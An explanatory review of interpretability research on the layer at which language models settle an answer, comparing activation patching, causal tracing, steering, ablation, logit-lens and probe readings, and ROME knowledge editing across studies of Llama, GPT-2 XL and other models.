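# Do steering, editing and ablation studies agree on where language models commit to an answer?

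## Layers, token positions and what it means to commit

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To produce each token, the model runs the text so far through a stack of processing blocks called layers, in what is known as a forward pass. Small models have one or two dozen layers, and the largest open models have more than a hundred. The answer to a question comes out only after the last layer, but interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have tried to find the layer by which it is settled. They change something inside the model at one layer after another and record where the change no longer alters the answer. This depth is useful for deciding at which layer to monitor or steer a model. But the published depths differ, partly because "the model has committed by layer L" has at least four meanings.

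### One prompt through a 32-layer model

Almost all current language models are transformers. At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which holds 4,096 numbers in a typical 32-layer model. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small feed-forward network), and both read the vector and add something to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update as a plain sum, which in words is:

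vector after layer L = vector after layer L−1 + attention output + MLP output

After the top layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The MLP part works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The final token of the prompt is therefore the only position that can draw on the whole prompt, and its vector after the top layer determines the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes it the natural place to look for any computation that needs the whole prompt.

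In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They swapped parts of the residual stream between pairs of prompts, searching at each layer for a small subspace that carried only one part of the problem, such as the starting month. For the months task, the subspace had eight dimensions. If they moved the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" and the model answered December, which is two months after October, they had located the starting month.

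The number "six" reaches the last position at layer 15. When the vector at that position enters the MLP part of layer 18, it contains both the month and the number, and swapping either one gives the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. That MLP adds six to eight, because August is the eighth month, and gets 14. Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, do most of this addition. Just above the MLP, swapping the input month succeeds about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the result works almost every time. Higher layers turn 14 into February.

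Models differ in size, so researchers often give relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. The addition happens at layer 18 of 32, a relative depth of 56%. Papers don't all number the first layer the same way, and an offset of one moves a result in a 32-layer model by three percentage points. Very small differences in depth therefore mean little.

Llama can answer a month question wrongly even when it has computed the correct sum. Feucht and colleagues took questions it had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", and moved the model's internal state into a plain addition prompt. The model then gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions. This suggests that by layer 18 the model has often settled on the sum, from which the month should follow, but not necessarily on the month itself.

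### Four ways to intervene

Most of the evidence on depth comes from four kinds of intervention. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run and measures the change in output. The experimenter chooses the layer and the token positions, often just one, and does not change the weights. Causal tracing is the variant that first corrupts the subject words with noise and then restores clean vectors.

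Knowledge editing changes a small set of weights, usually in the MLPs of one or a few layers, so that the model gives a new answer about some fact. The new weights apply at every position of every later prompt, although ROME, the best-known method, computes the change from the last token of the subject's name.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to push a model's behaviour in a particular direction. The vector is often the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Experimenters add it at a chosen layer, either at one token position or at all positions from some point onwards.

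Directional ablation removes the residual stream's component along a chosen direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Experimenters commonly do this at all layers and token positions at once, for instance with the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

### Reading a state without changing it

Two other methods, the logit lens and probes, are used to examine a model's activations without changing them. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the vector at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations.

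The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it stored information in the format the output layer expects, which is often untrue of early layers. The tuned lens corrects for this by fitting a linear adjustment for each layer, but early readings still mostly reflect word frequency. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and found that the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, against about a third of final predictions. Roughly 80% of those early predictions had changed by the final layer. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change at a given layer would alter the final one. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), it recovers tokens at earlier layers than the logit lens does. The layer at which an answer becomes readable therefore depends partly on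 the method used.

More seriously, a readable answer may play no part in producing the output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens "fundamentally correlational rather than causal", which is also true of probes. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe could best read a conversation partner's level of expertise at layer 8, but interventions on it began to affect the output only near layer 36. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for truthful and deceptive answers. Removing the features that the probe shared with the model's own computation flipped the model's output far more than removing features that only the probe used. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

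Readings can give some guidance about causes. Gupta and colleagues copied activations from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice question, and the copied state began to force a sentiment label at the depth where they had already seen a transition with the tuned lens. They needed the intervention to establish that the two matched.

### Four meanings of "committed by layer L"

The claim that a model commits to an answer at layer L can mean that the answer can be read at that layer, or that a state copied from that layer is enough to produce the answer. It can also mean that changing earlier tokens no longer matters from layer L on, or that nothing later can reverse the answer.

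Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, study commitment in the sense of when an answer becomes readable. They gave four models 100 four-option questions from each of four datasets and used the logit lens to rank the option labels at every layer. Their "hard decision layer" is where the option that eventually wins makes its biggest jump in the ranking. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is layer 18 of 32 on three of the datasets and layer 23 on the fourth. The name is too strong for the Llama result. On the science dataset QASC, accuracy as read by the lens jumps from 28% to 59% at the hard decision layer, then climbs to 74% by the final layer. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the eventual winner still has an average rank of 1.97 after the jump, roughly second place. The name fits Qwen3-4B better, because from layer 25 on the eventual winner is nearly always ranked first and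 accuracy hardly changes. The study did not intervene on the answer, so it does not show how easily the answer could still have changed.

Testing whether a layer's state is sufficient to produce an answer requires patching, which means copying that state from one run into another. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, did this with three-digit additions in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, using sums that the model writes as a single token. Yan copied the last position's vector from one addition into another and checked whether the model then gave the first addition's sum. It never did when the vector was copied at layer 16 or earlier, and it always did from layer 17 on. Layer 17 is therefore the earliest sufficient layer, the first at which the copied state is enough to produce the answer from its original run.

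A state can be sufficient to produce an answer even when the answer can't be reliably read from it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a single pair of prompts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model: "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the same sentence about the Colosseum. At layer 20, the logit lens applied at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into the Colosseum sentence at the same layer changes the output from Rome to Paris. The month questions show a similar gap at the last position. The result is sufficient there after layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably recover the model's circular arrangement of months until layers 22 to 25.

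To find where the earlier tokens stop mattering, Yan did the reverse patch and overwrote every position except the last. This carried the other addition's answer across about 99% of the time up to layer 16 and almost never from layer 17. The two results look like independent confirmation, but they are close to being one result. Putting A's last position into run B yields the same mixture of vectors as putting all of B's other positions into run A, so if the model gives A's answer in one case it must do so in the other. Better support comes from a different test, in which Yan zeroed the output of every attention part from some layer upwards. Starting at layer 18, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or more; starting at 17, it fell to about zero. (Yan's text puts the safe starting point at 17, but the tabulated figures fit the patching better, since the state that suffices is the one that layer 17's attention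 has already contributed to.)

Sufficiency and independence from the earlier tokens are no longer equivalent when an intervention changes only part of the prompt. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three 32-layer models questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vectors at "Italy" with those of "France" from another prompt. Swaps in the lower layers changed the answer to Paris, while swaps in the top third left it as Rome. The deepest layer at which a given intervention still changes the answer is its latest effective layer. The limit found here applies only to swaps at the country's name, because information about the country may already have spread to other tokens that the swap does not change.

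The kind of change matters too. On the same capital questions, copying the earlier tokens' vectors upwards unchanged did little harm from about layer 15, but replacing them with random vectors did little harm only from about layers 20 to 25. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports an older experiment on two smaller models that is consistent with the overall pattern. Cutting attention from the last position to the subject's name in the middle-upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%.

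In this one task, the last position is enough to determine the answer from layer 17 onward, and the other tokens stop mattering at the same depth. But the answer can still be changed after that. At layers 24 to 26, Yan could rewrite individual digits of the sum by subtracting a direction for the old digit and adding one for the new, as in an edit meant to turn 423 into 453.

Irreversibility is a useful standard for commitment only with a limit on what may do the reversing, since an experimenter can always overwrite the vector after the top layer. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) considers only the model's own later layers, so an answer is irrevocable if none of them corrects it, even when it is wrong. On rhyming couplets, the small model Gemma 2 2B meets that standard by the logit lens, because rhyme words appear at layer 14 and persist to the top. But in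 the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, they appear at layers 11 to 14 and are gone at layer 15.

In letter counting, a reversal can come as late as the last two layers. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word. Probes at the word's final token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, yet the models' answers were close to chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last two layers lowered the probability of the correct count by about 9 percentage points through the final attention part and 8 through the final MLP. Suppression probably doesn't explain all of the errors, because probes also did worse at the last position than at the word itself, which suggests that some information about the count never reached the last position.

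A *commitment depth* is a layer found by a sufficiency test or a latest-effective-layer test. A layer does not qualify just because a lens or probe can read the answer there. A commitment depth means little unless it is reported with the intervention, the token position and the threshold for success.

### Commitment across tokens

In research on written reasoning, "commit" refers to the token at which the answer becomes fixed, rather than the layer. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering runs a new forward pass for every token it writes. The comparison of steering, editing and ablation concerns layers within a single forward pass, so findings about written reasoning cannot settle whether the three methods agree.

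The clearest definition of commitment at a token position comes from *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026). They had Qwen3-4B answer simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether four numbers have an even sum, in a fixed five-line format with the verdict at the end. After each token, they computed the difference between the log probabilities of a "yes" continuation and a "no" continuation. *Answer onset* is the first token at which a parser can tell the answer from the text. *Commitment time* is the first token before onset at which the model favours its eventual answer by a set margin and after which the favoured answer does not flip before onset. In the main experiments, the margin corresponds to about 88% confidence in the favoured answer, counting only the two options. *Lead* is the number of tokens from commitment time to onset.

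In the even-sum task, the answer became visible at token 43 on average, but the preference had settled a mean of 17 tokens earlier, by about token 26. Across the four main conditions, this mean lead ranged from 17 to 31 tokens. The measure tracks the answer the model will write, whether or not it is correct, and eight runs settled early on a wrong answer. It is also retrospective, because only the finished text can confirm that the preference didn't flip later. When Zhang and colleagues steered the residual stream, they could nudge the preference but rarely changed the verdict. A lead of 17 tokens can't show which layers are involved, because every layer runs again at each of those tokens.

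In the July study *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) looked for early commitment by asking Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and a long written deliberation hardly helped. Jo then read activations from just before the recommendation with an "activation oracle", a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's internal states. The oracle reported "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, against 17% on unrelated text. It also reported "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving, so if the oracle is right, the model's answer still changed after it was readable. The samples are small, Jo probed only layer 18 of 36, and the apparent rise in "walk" readings over the course of the text was not statistically significant.

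## Activation patching: when the answer stops depending on the prompt tokens

Activation patching is the most direct way to find the layer in a single forward pass at which a model's answer stops depending on the prompt tokens. Repeating the patch at every layer gives a curve of effect against depth. Part of the curve's shape would be the same in any transformer, and part depends on the experimenter's design choices.

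### The three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure with three forward passes. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with the stored value from the clean run and lets the computation continue. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, the overwritten activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

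The usual measure is the logit difference, or LD. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and here LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised recovery is:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's preference. If LD is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run, recovery is 6/8, or 75%. Recovery can fall below 0 if the patch moves LD away from the clean value, or exceed 1 if it overshoots that value.

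### The ends of the curve

When two prompts differ in one token, such as "Italy" and "France", patching the whole residual stream at that token before the first layer turns one prompt into the other, so recovery is 100%. Patching the same position after the top layer gives 0% recovery, because no attention remains to carry the change to the last position. At the last position, patching before the first layer gives 0% recovery, because the final token is the same in both prompts. Patching there after the top layer gives 100% recovery, because the model uses only that vector to predict the next token.

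These endpoints hold for any transformer, even one with random weights. A falling curve at the source token and a rising curve at the last position are therefore not evidence of commitment, and the layer with the greatest effect at the last position is always the top one. The useful information is where the curves move between their endpoints and how quickly. In Yan's three-digit additions, success jumped from 0 to 100% between layers 16 and 17, so almost any threshold gives the same commitment depth. If recovery climbed slowly from layer 10 to layer 25, thresholds of 50% and 90% would give quite different depths.

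The guarantee applies only to patching the whole residual stream. Patching the output of a single attention or MLP component replaces one term in the sum that makes up the stream, and the effect can peak at any depth.

### Causal tracing and its two sites

Meng, Bau and colleagues published the best-known patching study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), before most of this advice appeared. They wanted to find where the 48-layer GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They used 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly. For the corrupted run, they kept the subject's name but added heavy random noise to its embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one clean vector at a time.

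Restoration helped at two sites. One was the last position in the upper layers, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising. They also note that restoring the final vector there brings back the original scores in full. The new discovery was an early site at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring that token's vector at layer 15, a relative depth of 31%, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. (An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would be closer to a third.)

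The effect at the early site rises and then falls across the layers, whereas the Italy–France curve only falls. This is probably because the noise covers the whole name but the restoration covers only one token. In the lowest layers, restoring the clean vector for "Needle" does not repair "Space". In higher layers, attention has gathered the name into its last token, so restoring that token has more effect. In still higher layers, attention has already moved the relevant information to the last position of the prompt, so the effect falls again.

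Meng and colleagues also tested attention and MLP outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs up to 1.6. At the last position, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked around layer 32. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, which attention then copies to the last position.

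The early site shows where the subject's token holds information that the answer will need, before that information reaches the last position, so it is not a commitment depth. The average also hides variation between facts. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". Editing experiments directly test the separate question of whether the early site is the best place to edit a fact.

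The pattern also appears in later models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four models, including two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens and let every position attend to every other.

### Corruption, metric and window

The strength of the early site depends heavily on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment on 145 pairs of matched facts, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject, but the peak barely stood out when they replaced the subject with a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. This difference can't be corrected for simply, because replacement gave the sharper peak in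 some arithmetic tasks on another model, GPT-J.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise not only removes information but also damages the model's machinery. Their evidence comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the smallest GPT-2 model should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads, which are separate units within an attention part, copy the right name. On clean prompts, these heads gave that name 58% of their attention on average, but with noise they split their attention almost evenly, with 26% on Mary and 21% on John. Restoring the heads that guide them brought back the full preference for Mary when the prompt was corrupted by replacing a name, but only about half of it when the prompt was corrupted with noise.

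The choice of metric can also shift the apparent location. With replacement, the last subject token had 4.3 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times by logit difference. Probability also can't fall below zero, so if corruption has already cut the right answer's probability to 3%, a component that works against that answer can barely lower it further.

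Metrics can also make a gradual change inside the model look abrupt. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the patched logit difference rises steadily with depth, from −4 at the first layer to +4 at the last. The probability of the patched-in answer would be 2% at the first layer, 12% a quarter of the way up and 88% three quarters of the way up. A success rate that counts only whether the top answer flips would jump from 0 to 100% at the midpoint.

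Restoring several layers at once inflates the peaks in the measured effect. In GPT-2 XL, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15. A ten-layer window also spans about a fifth of the model, so its centre locates the effect only roughly. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise, measuring logit differences, and trying single layers before windows.

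### Where the month stops mattering

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, measured the falling and the rising curve on the same prompts. Their Months task pairs each of twelve intervals with each of twelve starting months, giving 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from April is". They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered 95%, 85% and 70% of the prompts correctly when only the twelve month names counted as possible answers.

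They did not copy activations from one run to another. Instead, they added differences between averages, which makes the method a close relative of steering. For the input-centred intervention, they averaged the vectors at "April" over all prompts containing it, did the same for "June", and added the June average minus the April average to the starting month's token. For the output-centred intervention, they grouped prompts by the month the model went on to predict, averaged the last-position vectors in each group, and added the difference between two groups to the last position. They computed these vectors afresh at every layer and measured the effect as:

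shift = (logit of new answer − logit of old answer) after the intervention − the same difference before it

In all three models, changing the starting month had its main effect over roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the last position had its main effect over the last third. Since the starting month and the answer are both months, the input vector might have been influencing the answer directly, so Haim and McNamee also intervened on the interval word. Its effect was again concentrated in the earlier layers.

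They repeated the experiment with days of the week (49 prompts) and hours on a clock (144 prompts). They took the change point to be the intermediate layer where the interval curve and the output curve are closest together. When they instead used the point where the smoothed curves cross, the estimates for the three tasks agreed within 2.5% of model depth, which is less than one layer in a 32-layer model.

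This agreement is good evidence that the transition does not depend on whether the question is about months, days or hours. It is weaker evidence about questions in general, because all three tasks ask for small additions on a cycle in nearly the same words. Some crossing was also bound to happen, because the final word "is" holds almost no information about the months in the lowest layers, so the output-centred vector there is close to zero. In the highest layers, little attention remains to read the input tokens.

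The change point marks where two differently constructed vectors have about the same effect, so it is not a commitment depth. Doubling the length of one vector could move it. Feucht and colleagues located month addition in Llama-3.1-8B at a relative depth of 56%, somewhat below the two-thirds mark. Both results can be right, because the layer that computes a sum may differ from the layer where these curves cross.

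Haim and McNamee then replaced only the direction of a vector and kept its length. The output-centred intervention still worked in the last third of the layers, but the input-centred one did almost nothing at any depth. Changing only the length had no consistent effect anywhere. An input token can therefore appear decisive or irrelevant at the same layer, depending on the edit.

They also suggest that earlier studies fit the same division. Interventions built from representations of the prompt tended to work best in lower layers, and those built from the model's predictions in higher ones. If this is right, some of the disagreement between the depths that studies report comes from how researchers build their interventions, not from differences between models.

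### Skipping layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a change near the halfway point. They worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths word problems. They skipped a layer by passing its input on unchanged, then measured how much the contributions of higher layers changed. In one version, they skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and looked for effects only at later tokens.

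Skipping a layer in the lower half of the model disturbed the processing of later tokens, but skipping one in the upper half had little effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. Upper-half layers still mattered about as much as lower-half layers for the prediction at the current token. So layers from the middle onwards seem to work mostly on predicting the next token and to produce little that later positions use. Logit-lens predictions also began to converge on the final output around the middle layers.

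Another experiment, by Csordás and colleagues, comes closer to testing commitment. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's vector with an uninformative average, repeating this for every token and layer. On an arithmetic prompt, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly mattered after that. This is close to the 53% that Yan found for three-digit sums, but it rests on individual examples, and the result for a two-step factual question was less clear.

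Haim and McNamee could influence the same model through its input tokens up to roughly two-thirds of its depth, which is later than Csordás and colleagues found. Part of the gap may arise because Csordás and colleagues measured changes in output probabilities, while Haim and McNamee measured changes in logits, which can shift slightly without affecting the probabilities much.

Harder maths problems and questions with more reasoning steps did not shift the computation to higher layers, which suggests that one depth can be used for many questions. Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. This supports comparing models by relative depth, though the evidence comes from a single pair in one model family.

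### Settling the format before the answer

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to identify both the allowed outputs and the right one. In their "guess-then-refine" account, Gupta and colleagues treat the common words that dominate early tuned-lens readings as provisional guesses. On multiple-choice tasks, the valid options reached the top ranks of the lens readings within about the first half of the model, and the remaining layers chose among them. On a sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B on average favoured "positive" all the way to the last layer.

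Gupta and colleagues patched activations from a sentiment question into one with options A to D, and above a certain depth the patch switched the output from letters to sentiment labels. This tests the format more than the answer, because they counted which set of labels the output came from, not whether it matched the sentiment question's own answer. The model could have settled on giving a sentiment label at that depth without having settled on which one.

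The tuned lens predicted the depth of this switch well in three models but not in Llama3-8B. In that model, "neutral" ranked among the top sentiment answers although it was not an option. This made the transition appear later in the lens's predictions but did not delay it in the model's behaviour.

The lens readings also varied with the type of word. Words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 of 32, and nouns and verbs around layer 20. When the answer to a factual question took several tokens, the first token appeared only around layer 25. These results don't come from interventions, but they are a reason not to assume that a depth found with one-word answers applies to longer ones.

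Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated the choice of an option from the choice of its letter. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using four-option science questions. At the line break after the last option, a probe on the middle layers could already identify the winning option. When they shuffled the letters and left the option texts in place, the probe at the line break still tracked the position of the winning text but not its new letter. Just before the answer, probes tracked the letter instead.

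Wong and colleagues next patched the part of the residual stream that the probes read. Patching it at the line break had almost no effect on the answer, even though the winner was readable there. The effect was strong only at the opening bracket directly before the answer letter. They infer that the model first selects an option and later converts it into a letter. The selection readable at the line break may still be used, because the model may keep copies at other tokens or use a form of the information that the probe does not capture.

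A single multiple-choice answer can involve at least three separate commitments, to a format, an option and a letter. The option and the letter become readable at different token positions, so measuring depth only at the last position can miss where the model selects the option.

### Answers that flip near the top

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) could still change answers at around 90% of a model's depth. They further trained four existing models on invented biographies. For 1,000 of the people, they included two contradictory versions, which might name different universities. They prompted each model for the disputed fact and, at the last position, replaced one layer's attention output with the output from a prompt about another person, for whom the competing answer was correct. The success rate is the share of cases in which the answer flipped.

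For real-world facts, they could not easily find a suitable second prompt, so they took the replacement from a copy of the model they had trained without the contradictions.

| Model | Layers | Best layer, invented people | Answers flipped | Best layer, real-world facts | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 43 | 23.5% | 46 | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 14 | 72.6% | 14 | 42.5% |
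| OPT-2.7B | 32 | 28 | 64.9% | 28 | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 33 | 62.6% | 33 | 27.4% |

The architecture alone does not guarantee these peaks, because the patch replaced only an attention output, not the whole residual stream. The logit lens also suggests a late event. GPT-2 XL and its copy without contradictions grew more certain together until layer 40, where the model with conflicting facts began to lose confidence.

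The layer where patching flips the most answers is probably not where the model commits to an answer. Pham and colleagues focused on attention in the later layers, because the logit lens had shown the largest contributions there, and left the MLPs largely unexamined. When they patched 30 selected attention heads across several layers, flips rose from 23.5% to 77% in GPT-2 XL and to more than 98% in OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, which suggests that the decision is distributed over many layers. The late peaks show that an answer can still be changed long after the earlier prompt tokens have stopped mattering. Yan's edits to individual digits at layers 24 to 26 show the same for arithmetic.

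### States the model would not reach by itself

All of these experiments depend on the altered state resembling one the model could produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that it often doesn't. They tested three common intervention methods, including one that adds differences between average activations, and each moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

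A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r, with one at the far right edge and another at the top. An experimenter who combines the first state's horizontal coordinate with the second's vertical coordinate gets a point about 1.41r from the centre, well outside the circle.

Some departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others produce the expected answer by an abnormal route. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network that separates class A from class B, and added the difference between the class averages to B inputs. The network then classified them as A. But for one of the two B inputs, this result came entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input, so it showed nothing about how the network normally recognises class A. Haim and McNamee's vectors are also differences between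 averages, so the same concern applies to them.

Copying a complete vector from a real run avoids mixing coordinates, but the vector can still be incompatible with the other activations in the run that receives it. Wong and colleagues saw a likely case in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when they moved the option texts to different letters. Copying the whole vector at the line breaks after the options recovered 18% of the clean answer's logit, while copying only its component along one probe direction recovered 75%. In Qwen3-8B, the whole vector recovered more than the single direction, 91% compared with 38%. A weak patching effect at some layer may therefore mean that the copied state did not fit there, rather than that the model had already committed to an answer.

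## Knowledge editing: which layers can be rewritten

Knowledge editing can often change a model's answer from Seattle to Paris by rewriting almost any one layer, so success at a particular layer doesn't show that the answer comes from there. Editing can look like a stronger test than patching of where a model settles an answer, because a change to the weights affects every later forward pass, while a patch lasts for only one.

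### One matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their tracing results. ROME changes one matrix, W, in the MLP of one layer. The MLP multiplies its input by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by W, whose output goes into the residual stream. ROME treats W as a memory in which the input vector is a key and the output vector is its value. If the key stands for the Space Needle, the value should carry information the model has learned about it.

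To store a new fact, ROME needs a matrix W′ that turns a chosen key k\* into a chosen value v\* and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. This problem has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, measures how strongly keys in general use each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that many keys share, so the update relies on what distinguishes this key from others.

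The added term is rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. It leaves a regular pattern in the weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use it to identify the edited layer.

When k\* enters the new matrix, the denominator cancels and v\* comes out. When any other key k enters, the output moves by

(v\* − Wk\*) × r, where r = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

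If r is 0.05 for another landmark, its value moves 5% as far as the Space Needle's did, in the same direction, and if r is 0, it does not move.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

To find the key, ROME runs the model on "Space Needle" preceded by each of 50 short random texts. It averages the vectors that enter W at the token "Needle" in the chosen layer across the 50 runs, because the vector varies somewhat with the preceding words.

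ROME finds the value by gradient descent. It searches for a vector that, when it replaces the MLP's output at "Needle", makes the model answer "Paris" to a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". A second term in the objective penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The weights stay fixed during this search, and ROME then uses the formula to write the pair into W.

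When the edited model processes "Space Needle", the key at "Needle" is close to k\*, so the MLP's output is close to v\*. Attention in higher layers can then carry the new information to the last position. Most other tokens produce quite different keys, and W′ maps them to almost the same outputs as W did.

Meng and colleagues chose the last subject token because they had found the early site there with causal tracing. But at "Needle" the model has not yet processed "is in the city of". The edit therefore changes the information the model will have about the Space Needle when it reaches those words, not a choice it has already made between Seattle and Paris.

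ROME worked well on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues compiled for testing edits. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects for which the original answer was still correct, that answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time after editing, compared with 78.1% before.

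In a sweep over layers and tokens, edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over best to new wordings at layer 18 of 48. Tracing had peaked nearby, at layer 15, so the two results seemed consistent.

However, Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit can't show which layer held the old fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different architecture, describes the method as starting from the general assumption that any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory. That too would let a layer accept a new association whether or not it held the old one.

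### Tracing does not predict where edits work

The match between layers 15 and 18 is between averages, so it could arise even if tracing didn't help predict where to edit any particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, and their result changed the debate.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that the 28-layer GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLPs in windows of five layers and recorded the largest effect at each layer. They then used ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one at a time. Their rewrite score is the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

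rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If an edit raises the probability of the new answer from 2% to 99%, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 99%.

Edits scored 99% on average at layer 6, the default for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Edits at the usual layers worked even though tracing had placed many of the facts well outside that range, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

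Hase and colleagues found that facts were no easier to rewrite at the layers where tracing located them. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was near zero at most layers and slightly negative, at −0.13, at layer 6. In their regressions, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Most of the 94.7% of variance explained probably comes from the contrast between the top layer, layer 28, and the rest. The regression errors in the paper are about what one would expect if almost every edit failed at layer 28 and almost every edit at the other layers succeeded. The 94.7% therefore does not mean that success varied widely from layer to layer.

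On paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in scores. That left plenty of variation between facts, but tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points. This helps to answer the objection to the main finding that tracing has little left to predict when nearly all scores below the top layer are close to 100%.

Hase and colleagues also considered whether most facts are spread across so many layers that an edit at any layer affects part of them. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

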